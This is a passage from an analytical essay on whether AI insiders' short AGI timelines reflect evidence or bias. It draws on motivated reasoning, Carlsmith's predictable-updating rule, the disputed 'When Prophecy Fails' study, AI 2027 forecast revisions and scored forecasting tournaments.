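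Other evidence doesn't fit the idea that closeness to AI makes people cautious. Anthropic's staff thought that AI made them 12 times as productive, and nearly all the researchers who spoke to Sun off the record expected mass job losses.

Producers are also hard to tell apart from users. Myanna Lahsen raised this objection about climate models, which researchers build in several places, after interviewing modellers and the atmospheric scientists they worked with. She found that modellers were sometimes worse than users at spotting a model's flaws. An engineer at Anthropic who writes code with Claude is also building one model while using another. She may understand exactly how the company trains Claude and have no idea how badly it handles a dispute between a landlord and a tenant.

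A forecast can also be early without being confident. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 25% chance of arriving after 2050 has an earlier median, but far more doubt, than someone who is 95% sure it will arrive between 2034 and 2036. A proper test would ask training engineers, product managers, sales staff and investors for a full range of dates and compare how wide the ranges are. The surveys described so far didn't separate these groups.

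### What experts think their peers believe

People respond to what they think their colleagues believe, and they can misjudge it. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in February and March 2025 about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. They asked participants how likely it was that a digital mind would exist by 2040, and to predict the median answer among experts in their own group. Participants could earn more money if their predictions were accurate.

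| Group | Number of people | Average prediction of the group's median | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds research | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophy, cognitive science and other academic fields | 20 | 33.2% | 35% |
| Professional forecasters | 7 | 30.4% | 15% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 32% | 31.5% |

The AI experts underestimated their peers by 18 percentage points, an error that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.01). The digital minds researchers also guessed too low, but their error could easily have been chance. The forecasters guessed far too high, but with only seven of them it is hard to conclude anything.

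Caviola and Saad suggest several explanations. The AI experts may have thought they knew something their peers didn't, or that other people were too cautious. Professional pressure may stop people from admitting they expect digital minds soon, which would make the view look rarer than it is. Or the survey may have attracted unusually confident people, in which case participants could have judged their field correctly but failed to allow for who had answered.

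Only two of the 67 participants worked in industry, and their forecasts were about digital minds rather than AGI, so the result is little direct evidence about frontier companies. But it counts against the simplest account of conformity, in which experts exaggerate how confident their colleagues are and then copy them, because these experts seem to have been confident while thinking their colleagues were doubtful.

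Opinion in such a group can seem to change overnight when people reveal what they already believed. Suppose half of a team expects AGI soon, but each of them thinks she is in a small minority. One person resigns and says why, and ten colleagues announce that they agree. Nobody has changed their mind, but the ten may then treat one another's announcements as new evidence and become more confident than before. The rush of support for Coxon may have come partly from people who already shared his view. Hubinger and Marks endorsed his warning within days, and they can hardly have formed their views that week.

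### Who gains if AGI is near

Colleagues would influence one another even without money at stake, but many insiders also stand to gain more financially from AGI in three years than from AGI in 15. An investor who wants a return of 20% a year will pay about $58 today for $100 due in three years, but only about $6.50 for $100 due in 15. The earlier payoff is therefore worth nearly nine times as much now. A company that has to pay for computing power this year needs investors to believe that the payoff is close.

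Promises can be profitable even if they later fail. Brown and Michael point out that high expectations can raise a company's share price immediately, and that the gains can pay for research or reward staff. If the technology disappoints, much of the loss falls on investors, patients and public bodies, while the entrepreneurs can move on to the next speculative field. Marc Audétat of the University of Lausanne calls the wider system a "regime of promising". He argues that promises about new technologies, including AI, are part of how innovation works and help determine which research gets funded.

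An early date also helps with recruitment, since people will put up with long hours for two years if they think those are the years that count. It gives anyone with ideas about AI more political influence too. Sun says that when she visited Washington in February, policymakers were still dismissing AI models as "stochastic parrots", which only recombine the text they have seen. By March they were scrambling because their constituents were worried, and she says demand for ideas about AI now exceeds supply.

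Some of the reward for believing is personal. Romero jokes that the singularity might remain forever imminent, "close enough to command your life; distant enough for your actions to still matter". That is also the most flattering timeline for people who build AI. If AGI were 50 years off, today's engineers would play only a minor part in building it, and if it were certain to arrive next month, they would have nothing left to do.

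People outside the companies have motives too. Nonprofits that warn about AI need donations, and donors give more readily to urgent causes. A columnist who has built a readership by mocking AI forecasts would risk losing readers if she changed her mind.

### How a wish can shape an honest belief

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, explains how motives can distort beliefs without anyone lying. Sometimes people want to reach an accurate conclusion, and sometimes they want to reach a particular one. Even then, they can't believe whatever they like, because they need a case that they think would persuade a neutral observer. So they search their memories and the evidence for support, and don't notice that the search is one-sided.

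In one of Kunda's experiments, students read an article describing caffeine as a serious health risk for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found the article less convincing than women who drank little. Among the men, to whom the warning did not apply, how much coffee they drank made little difference.

An engineer with company shares might similarly accept a steep graph at a glance, but check every line of a paper claiming that progress has stalled. She would feel rigorous while doing it, and might find real mistakes. Her preferences can easily affect her forecast of when AGI will arrive, because definitions vary and a forecaster can choose between doubling times of 89 and 196 days. Preferences could hardly affect judgements of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because a computer could check every step.

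What Kunda's theory predicts depends on which conclusion an employee would like to reach, and she presumably doesn't want to conclude that her work may kill her family. Her shares, status and self-respect would benefit most if AI had enormous effects, arrived soon and proved manageable, and if the world were safer with her company in the lead than with a rival. The theory can therefore help explain why staff might overestimate the speed of progress. It explains even better the belief Coxon described at Anthropic, that nobody else would act responsibly. It doesn't explain nearly as well why Hubinger would say in public that his employer has no plan for aligning superintelligence.

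### Is it marketing?

A blunter explanation is that insiders don't believe what they say. Sun says her editors suspect marketing because cryptocurrency was also promoted as something that would change the world, and it led to a good deal of fraud.

One reply to the charge that the belief is marketing is that fear is unpleasant, and people don't usually seek therapy over claims they make only to sell a product. Jack Clark's account of his discomfort is hard to read as a sales pitch. But an unpleasant belief can also be rewarding, because someone who is frightened of AI may feel that her life has never been so important.

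Warnings also bring regulation and public anger, so if they were meant to win over the public, they have failed badly. Sun says ordinary people are told that AI will help them write emails and that it might take their jobs and kill them, and they think this is a bad trade. Protesters have fought data centres, students have booed at graduations, and somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. After a roundtable with AI executives, Sun concluded that advertising could no longer repair the industry's reputation.

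The warnings could still be aimed at investors, who might think that anything powerful enough to end the world is worth owning. Large companies might also welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. That theory doesn't explain why Coxon said that a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities might be necessary, since such a ban would hurt the leading companies most.

Some insiders have also given up money. Coxon gave up Anthropic shares, which is good evidence that he is sincere but little evidence about the colleagues who stayed. Romero claims that there are many people like Coxon and that most of the industry shares his worries, but he cites only a handful of posts and gives no count.

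The idea that AI will radically change the world is older than the investment in today's AI companies, so that investment can't have created it. The mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, and Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded. But investment may have helped decide which believers got to run companies.

This reply defends the belief that AI is dangerous better than the belief that it will change the world soon. Good and Bostrom argued that superintelligence was possible and could be disastrous. The widespread conviction that it is only a few years away is much newer, and it grew while investment soared. Rapid progress could have caused both, so the timing doesn't show that the short forecasts are marketing, though the age of the original idea doesn't rule that out.

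### Observations that would tell the difference

If insiders were exaggerating to sell something, they should be more doubtful in private than in public, as the xenotransplantation researchers were. Coxon reports that executives and senior researchers are more convinced of the danger in private. On the speed of change, Sun's sources still expected mass job losses when they knew nobody would quote them. But they were talking to a journalist, and some may have been trying to impress her.

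METR found that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration, whereas a company marketing its own progress would be expected to overstate it. Anthropic had its own reasons for saying less, such as keeping secrets from competitors, but the finding still counts somewhat against the view that the company's talk of acceleration is mostly hype.

The timing of forecasts could also help show whether they are marketing. If they are, leaders' predicted dates should move earlier just before their companies raise money, whether or not there is new evidence. Someone could check this by comparing several years of dated forecasts with the dates of funding rounds. Single cases are hard to interpret. For example, Levent Alpöge released his proof the day after Anthropic's share sale, although releasing it a few days earlier would presumably have raised the price. But the law restricts what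 a company can say around a share sale, so the delay may not have been voluntary.

Researchers could also follow people who leave the industry and sell their shares. If they soon start predicting later dates for radical change, their pay was probably influencing them. Christiano has become one of the most alarmed people in the field since leaving OpenAI, but he is an imperfect example because he now sits on its foundation's board.

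Sun talks to every camp, including companies, academics, independent experts and both political parties. When many of them agree, as they do about the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, she concludes that the claim probably isn't hype. This method works well if the camps have separate evidence. For example, a security researcher can watch a model break into a test system herself. But if a professor, a congressional aide and an engineer all expect AGI by 2030 because they have seen METR's graph, their agreement adds very little evidence beyond the graph.

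Proof that someone is sincere doesn't show that they are unbiased. An engineer who turns down a fortune in shares so that she can warn the public clearly believes what she says. But she may have read a book about superintelligence at school, joined a company full of people who had read it too, heard about the same test result from five colleagues, and looked harder for mistakes in papers she disagreed with. Giving up the shares doesn't undo any of that, so her listeners still need to know what the test result was.

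## How the belief changes when predictions fail or come true early

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated a 5% chance that misaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He soon more than doubled the figure. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023), he says he may have seen enough worrying evidence in between to justify the change, but that he may also just have been wrong the first time.

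He had a reason to doubt his first estimate of 5%. In the same report he had given a 65% chance that people would build the dangerous kind of AI by 2070. Since 5% is about 8% of 65%, he was implying that once such machines existed, he would be about 92% confident that all would be well. But when he imagined facing machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than that, and he could have taken that fear into account in 2021.

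### Counting tomorrow's alarm today

Carlsmith was applying a rule of probability. The probability you give something today should equal the average of the probabilities you expect to give it later, weighted by how likely you are to end up at each. If A is the catastrophe and E is a piece of evidence that may turn up, then

P(A) = P(E) × P(A if E) + P(not E) × P(A if not E)

In Carlsmith's example, you think there is an 80% chance that GPT-6, which was still a distant model when he wrote, will be "scary smart". If it is, you will put the risk of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Your estimate of the risk today should therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. If you say 10% because GPT-6 seems far away, you are ignoring alarm that you already expect to feel.

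You can follow the rule and still predict which way you will probably change your mind, though people often assume you can't. At 42%, you are 80% sure that you will become more worried, but you would rise by only 8 points. In the less likely case you would fall by 32 points, so the two changes cancel out once each is weighted by its probability.

The rule also limits how much more worried you can expect to become. The chance that your probability will ever grow x-fold can't exceed 1/x, because otherwise the average of your possible future probabilities would be higher than today's. Someone who puts the risk at 1% must therefore think it at most 10% likely that they will ever put it at 10%. The limit also applies to the probability of avoiding catastrophe, so someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should think it at most 1% likely that they will ever drop to 99%.

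A person can consistently think AI is probably safe and still expect to become more worried. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace of AI Impacts with the example of a boat on a river. You think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. You will probably reach that point, see no sign and raise your estimate to 10%. A skeptic who expects AGI but thinks it is probably harmless is in a similar position. She can expect to become a little more worried as AGI approaches, but if her estimate of the risk jumps to 50%, either she has learned something besides the fact that AGI is closer or her first estimate was too low.

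### Why the gut needs to see it

Carlsmith's stated beliefs allowed for rapid progress, yet he was shaken when he first tried the language models of 2023. He compares himself to a recruit who says he expects the trenches to be horrible but leaves home cheerfully. The recruit's belief may be accurate, but he can't feel what it means while surrounded by flags and smiling relatives.

Carlsmith's gut expectations had left out fairly obvious things. He had used Siri but had never pictured a cleverer AI that he could simply talk to. When a friend pointed out that intelligent agents would soon be living in computer simulations, Carlsmith agreed. Months later he read a paper in which 25 AI characters in a game-like town organised a Valentine's party. It showed him almost nothing that he hadn't already expected, yet his gut feeling shifted towards believing that he lived in a simulation himself.

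The lag can cost money. Suppose you expect to put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if GPT-6 turns out to be frighteningly capable. You agree that, if it does, you will sell a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens. When you see the model, the risk starts to feel real and you put it at 50%. You now have to sell a ticket you value at $50 for $30.

But the fear people feel when a danger is close isn't always more accurate. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that she will think a crash likely once she is on the plane, but she shouldn't raise her estimate in advance. Carlsmith has more trust in his future judgement because he will know more about AI by then. He applies the same principle to reassurance, so if he meets an advanced AI and finds it less frightening than he expected, he should take that seriously too.

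The same lag may explain why METR's report on Anthropic could still surprise Zvi's readers. Carlsmith's account also suggests a check for anyone who waits for respectable support before worrying. If an article in *Nature* would raise your estimate to 10%, and you think such an article is quite likely within five years, your estimate should already be well above 1%.

### What happened to the flying saucer group

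Some critics compare AI insiders to doomsday groups to explain why AI forecasts persist. The best-known account of such groups is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their paid observers joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that aliens sent her messages. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first.

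Neither the saucers nor the flood came. Early that morning Martin announced a new message that God had spared the world because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, followers who had shunned reporters now sought them out. The psychologists concluded that when committed believers support one another, a failed prediction can make them recruit harder. A year later Festinger published his theory of cognitive dissonance, about the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict and what they do to relieve it.

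Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar, checked the story against Festinger's papers, including a newly unsealed box of notes. In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025), he argues that every major claim in Festinger's book is false and that its authors knew it.

The group was trying to recruit people well before the flood was due. The book says Martin's follower Charles Laughead sent an announcement to more than 50 editors and publishers and none printed it, but Kelly found it in a UFO magazine from September 1954. The researchers recorded in their own notes that followers worked hard to convert five visiting teenagers. The group broke up soon after the flood failed to come. In 1955 Martin told another UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucermen to pick her up physically, and she never defends the prophecy in the 24 volumes of her later teachings.

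The researchers also influenced what they were studying. The followers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". After the saucers failed to appear, he criticised Martin's first explanation and walked out. He then returned and declared that his doubts were gone. Festinger noted that Martin brightened and began to write, and the result was the message about the world being spared.

Kelly's case is strongest on recruitment and interference, because there he relies on notes the researchers made at the time. He has less evidence about what people privately believed. He found no record that Laughead or his wife Lillian ever formally recanted, and he infers from their silence about the prophecy that they dropped it. Martin and the Laugheads kept believing in messages from aliens. Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief (*Alarm Bells Went Off*) that their commitment to those beliefs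 deepened, and that flaws in this one study weaken the theory of cognitive dissonance less than Kelly thinks.

Kelly and Gulyas are partly judging different beliefs. Belief in Martin's prediction of a flood on a particular day barely lasted past that week, while the belief in aliens that had produced the prediction lasted for decades. Similarly, someone can abandon the prediction that AGI will arrive by 2027 and still expect it to arrive later.

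However, critics of AI forecasters can't rely on the book's main lesson, that believers double down after a failed prediction. Kelly cites studies of Pentecostals, a Baha'i group and Jehovah's Witnesses in which failed predictions generally weakened belief or recruitment. If that is the usual result, critics need another explanation when a belief survives a failed forecast.

### AGI as religion and as conspiracy theory

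The religious comparison also has support beyond Festinger's work. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci examined popular writing by roboticists and futurists such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. He found the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which a flawed world is about to give way to a perfect one and the saved receive new bodies. In the modern version, people copy their minds into machines. Geraci also argued that such promises bring the field prestige and money. His comparison is strongest as a claim about where these expectations come from. Engineers didn't derive immortality or a single moment of transformation from their data, so people who find those ideas natural have reason to ask why.

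The journalist Will Douglas Heaven went further in an October 2025 essay, *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (titled *Are you feeling it?* in MIT Technology Review). He doesn't dispute that AI researchers have achieved remarkable things. His best argument is that no result seems to count against the belief in AGI. People don't agree on what AGI is, so nobody can show that it has failed to arrive. He writes that believers just moved their dates when GPT-5 disappointed people in the summer of 2025.

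Heaven quotes Jeremy Cohen, who studied an Arizona community whose members thought they were immortal. When members died, the others decided the dead had done something wrong. An executive at an AI company told the magazine that AGI always has to be six months to a year away, because a later date wouldn't attract recruits.

A forecaster can honestly keep pushing back her date for AGI, even though this looks like a trick. Suppose she thinks that AGI, if it hasn't arrived yet, always has a 13% chance of arriving within the next year. Her median date is then always about five years away, so if she says 2030 at the start of 2026, she will say 2032 at the start of 2028. But by then she must also have cut her probability of AGI by the end of 2030 from 50% to about 34%. If she moves the date but leaves that probability at 50%, she is protecting her belief from the evidence of two years without AGI.

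She should also begin to doubt the yearly rate. If she started out evenly split between a theory that gives AGI a 20% chance each year and one that gives it 1%, she should be about 26% confident in the faster theory after five years without AGI, and about 1% confident after 20. Early successes should raise confidence in the faster theory. If one theory gave an event a 10% chance by some date and another gave it 40%, and the event happens in time, someone who was evenly split should become 80% confident in the second.

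David Krueger, an AI researcher who expects AGI in perhaps five years, told Heaven that the belief that AGI won't happen is the real article of faith. Skeptics can change their standards too, for example by deciding that whatever AI has just learned to do never required intelligence. Like believers, they can test themselves by saying in advance which result would change their minds.

A likeness to religion can't show whether predictions about AI are right. People described nuclear weapons in the language of Armageddon, and the weapons worked. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* nevertheless infers from the likeness that warnings about AI matter less for policy and are more interesting as a sign of ancient fears. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, the political scientist Jon Lindsay (2025) says more modestly that white-hot excitement about AGI makes him suspicious. That is a good reason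 to check the evidence, which could still show that the excitement is justified.

### Herbert Simon and the spring of 2020

Two of AI's founders, who had built some of the first AI programs, were confidently wrong about dates. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Many others also made dated predictions about AI, and Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala later collected 95 such predictions.

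In the late 1950s, Simon had also predicted, with Allen Newell, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. They were right that computers would become good enough, but their date was about 30 years too early, which would have hurt anyone who had planned a career around it.

People who believe the warnings about AI prefer to compare them to early 2020. On 25 February Nancy Messonnier, an official at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, told reporters that the coronavirus would spread in American communities and that disruption to everyday life might be severe. The country had only a few dozen known cases, and the president was saying the virus was under control. Within three weeks schools were closing across the country. Many people had stayed calm because they saw nothing unusual around them,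 but those who had seemed hysterical had correctly projected how fast cases would grow.

Epidemiologists who warned about COVID-19 in 2020 had past pandemics to learn from and knew how infections spread, and events tested their warning within weeks, whereas nobody has seen AGI arrive before. People also remember the 2020 warning because it came true, unlike the one in 1976, when the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came.

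The choice between these precedents can matter more than the evidence. Suppose one person starts from failed AI predictions and gives radical change by some date a 5% chance, while another starts from pandemic warnings and gives it 50%. Both then see a result that they agree is three times as likely if the change is coming as if it isn't. The first moves to 14% and the second to 75%, which leaves them 61 points apart.

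Simon and Minsky extrapolated from programs that worked on small, tidy problems, and had no long record of progress on harder ones. Today's forecasters are better placed because they have measured trends and products that people pay for. But the trends come largely from tidy tasks, and METR has found that models do worse when work calls for judgement, so today's forecasters could be making a similar mistake. Neither precedent fits well enough to supply a starting probability on its own, so a careful forecaster would try both and report how far apart the answers are.

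### How safety researchers took the setbacks of late 2025

OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 disappointed many users, and investors began to talk of a bubble. David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI czar, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and his colleague Sriram Krishnan said that events had effectively disproved the idea of imminent AGI. One disappointing release could not disprove that idea, though it was modest evidence for slower progress. Within months, models were improving quickly again.

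For Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the journalist Garrison Lovely drew on interviews with 20 people who study or campaign on AI safety and governance to find out whether the setbacks had changed their minds. Most now expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before, and some were relieved. "Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish. But they thought AGI was as dangerous as ever, and they saw the talk of a bubble as only a minor obstacle.

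Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that the case for worrying "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that AGI would demand far more attention even if it took as long as 30 years to become possible. She pointed out that experts used to expect AGI in many decades and now mostly expect it within 20 years, so most of that shift remained after a delay of a year or two.

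That is a fair defence of the claim that AI is dangerous, since a slow year is little evidence about whether people could control a superintelligence. But anyone who had argued for emergency measures because AGI was two years away had a weaker case after learning that it was probably five years away, even if the danger was unchanged. The interviewees seem to have accepted at least the later dates. It is harder to tell whether any of them also became less sure that AGI would come at all.

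### AI 2027, moved back and then forward

The AI Futures Project is a better test because its forecasters publish dates and explain their revisions. In April 2025 they released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo's own median for AGI was then 2028. In November he said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now told people "around 2030".

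In April 2026 he moved his median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than he had assumed. By November, after METR's report on Anthropic, the whole group had also brought forward its forecast for a more demanding milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, to 2027.

These dates don't form a single series because the milestones differ. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) used roughly the same definition for everybody: the point at which AI could do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. It shows that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025, as did Dario Amodei, the Metaculus community and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved theirs earlier in the first months of 2026, a change the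 paper attributes to rapid progress at Anthropic. Everyone in the comparison who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier, though they were reacting to much the same news.

The pattern looks more like learning than defending a belief. People protecting a failed prophecy have a reason to postpone it, but no reason to bring it forward again and risk the embarrassment of another failure soon. Kokotajlo also conceded that progress had been slow while officials in Washington were using the slowdown against people like him.

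The evidence from 2025 supported a later date. When the group graded *AI 2027*, it found that progress had lagged behind the scenario. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Lifland reports that Kokotajlo and his colleague Thomas Larsen had overestimated 2025 progress on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. But the wider survey he describes gave little help in choosing between dates, because forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later.

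A small change of mind can move a forecaster's median by two years. Suppose she gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and an 8% chance of arriving in each of the few years after that. If the 8% figures stay the same, she has to lower the 50% to 34% to move her median to the end of 2030. Evidence that is about twice as likely if progress is slow would be enough. It wouldn't be suspicious if she later returned to 50%, because under Carlsmith's rule she could have given that round trip a chance of up to about 52% in advance. Repeated swings are more suspicious. One reader of his essay calculated that ten trips from 20% to 30% and back should have less than half a percent chance.

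We can't tell from the medians whether the slow months of 2025 made the group less sure that AGI is coming within a generation. An outsider would have to compare the group's probability, before and after the slowdown, that AGI would arrive later than, say, 2045. Heaven's complaint would be fair if five years of disappointing progress had never raised that probability.

FutureSearch's author says good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way their forecasts will move next, but admits to a strong feeling about which way their own will. Carlsmith would accept that feeling if a less likely but larger change in the other direction balanced the expected one. If the author can't think of such a change, they should adjust their probability of AGI by any given year now.

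## Whether insiders have forecast better than outsiders

If working close to AI makes people better at predicting it, insiders should have predicted more accurately than outsiders on questions whose answers are now known. Several groups have scored forecasts about benchmarks, company revenue and mathematical problems. Few of these forecasters seem to have worked at frontier companies, so the results mostly compare people who study AI, or worry about it, with people who have a proven forecasting record.

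### How to score a forecast

The Brier score, which averages the squared gaps between forecasts and outcomes, is one way to rank forecasters. Another way is to compare only the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. Suppose Priya gave an event a 20% chance and Tom gave it 10%. If it happens, the result favours Priya by 2 to 1. If they give the same probabilities on a second, unrelated question and that event also happens, the two results together favour her by 4 to 1. Statisticians usually add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves, and call the total the logarithmic score. The penalty for false certainty is severe, because anyone who gave 0% to something that then happened gets an infinitely bad score.

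Forecasters can also score well because their questions are easy. Someone who predicts a dry day in the Sahara every morning will nearly always be right, without any skill. Researchers therefore compare forecasters' answers to the same questions with each other and with the predictions of a simple rule, such as "nothing will change".

A forecast can't be scored until its question has a clear answer, and many questions about AI take years to get one. The funder Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts on 111 such questions in 2019. By June 2023, 69 had an unambiguous answer, according to Open Philanthropy (2023).

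AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody can yet score a forecast of its date. Sarma and colleagues report that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards the earlier dates that company leaders were already giving. The outsiders may have learned something, or everyone may have overreacted to the same news, so the shift doesn't prove the leaders right.

Even questions with a deadline may do little to show who forecasts better. In 2022, experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he says so, but the superforecasters by only 99 to 91 if he doesn't, which is almost no evidence. Forecasts of human extinction are even less useful for this comparison. Nobody could score them if humanity died out, and if it survives to 2100, someone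 who gave extinction a 0.4% chance will have done only slightly better than someone who gave it 3%.

### The 2022 tournament

The Bostrom question comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and "domain experts", people with publications or work experience related to AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how the participants did.

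Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts forecasting on their own subjects. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. Educated members of the public did much worse, at about the 3rd percentile.

But individual forecasters, including experts, failed to beat two simple rules on these 38 questions, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 84th percentile, but even the median didn't beat extending the trend.

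The groups were about equally accurate in general, but not on AI. The institute reports how much probability each group had given to AI's actual results on four tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), QuALITY (reading comprehension) and the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
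| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

If the four questions are independent, their ratios multiply, and the results favour the experts by about 65 to 1. Someone who began undecided about which group understood AI progress better should then be more than 98% confident that it was the experts. But all four results depended on how quickly language models improved after 2022. If the four questions amount to one, the evidence is only as strong as a typical ratio, about 3 to 1, and confidence in the experts should rise to 75%. If they amount to two independent questions, the combined ratio is about 8 to 1.

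These ratios only compare the two groups with each other, and neither group did well. The experts gave the four outcomes an average chance of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. If the questions are independent, someone who had given each outcome a 50% chance would have beaten the experts by about 31 to 1.

The climate questions give another reason for caution. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. In both fields the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Perhaps AI experts knew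 more about AI, or perhaps experts tend to be optimistic about their own technology and AI happened to be the one that advanced quickly. Six questions are too few to tell which explanation is right.

Superforecasters had not proved themselves on questions like these either. Most earned the title by predicting events a year or less ahead, while the Olympiad question took about three years to settle. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days.

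### Months of debate

The tournament was also meant to bring the two sides closer to agreement. Participants could earn money for persuading one another, but few changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that at the end, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster 9%. A catastrophe was defined as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. For extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, the medians were 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters.

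Part of the problem was practical. In Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was unusually worried about AI. McCluskey wanted to focus on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability, but the organisers spread the debate over 59 questions and encouraged everyone to cover at least 15. Another participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

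The disagreement was mostly about what would happen after AI became highly capable, rather than how fast it would progress. When the institute told superforecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose from 0.38% to only 1%. A better forecasting record on MATH or MMLU can't show whether that estimate is right, because those questions were about what AI would be able to do.

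The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-run risk. Participants who were good at guessing what others would say gave lower estimates of risk, but that skill doesn't show that they understood the danger better. Long-run estimates can also depend heavily on how the question is worded. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of extinction as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of as a percentage, their answers were about a million times lower. An institute employee said the size of the effect surprised the researchers, though he expected it to be smaller among forecasters and experts.

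McCluskey also noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he met, though he met only some of the 169. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement tries to find the best ways of doing good, and many of its members worry about AI. So the experts may have forecast AI better because they already took rapid progress seriously. Their forecasts are little evidence of whether access to unreleased models helps.

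### A year of forecasts by people who expected AGI soon

The newsletter AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast what would happen in 2025. Most of them heard about the survey from the newsletter or on X. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as extinction. Many insiders hold similar beliefs, but most of the respondents did not have insiders' access.

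Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results. The questions covered money, public opinion and five benchmarks, which test machine-learning research (RE-Bench), fixing software (SWE-bench Verified), hacking (Cybench), using a computer (OSWorld) and very hard mathematics (FrontierMath).

| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
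| RE-Bench (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, at the current rate | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans calling technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

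Scores on all five benchmarks rose a lot, and the median forecast was close on most of them. The main miss was Cybench, where some forecasters had assumed that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because doing so would attract scrutiny.

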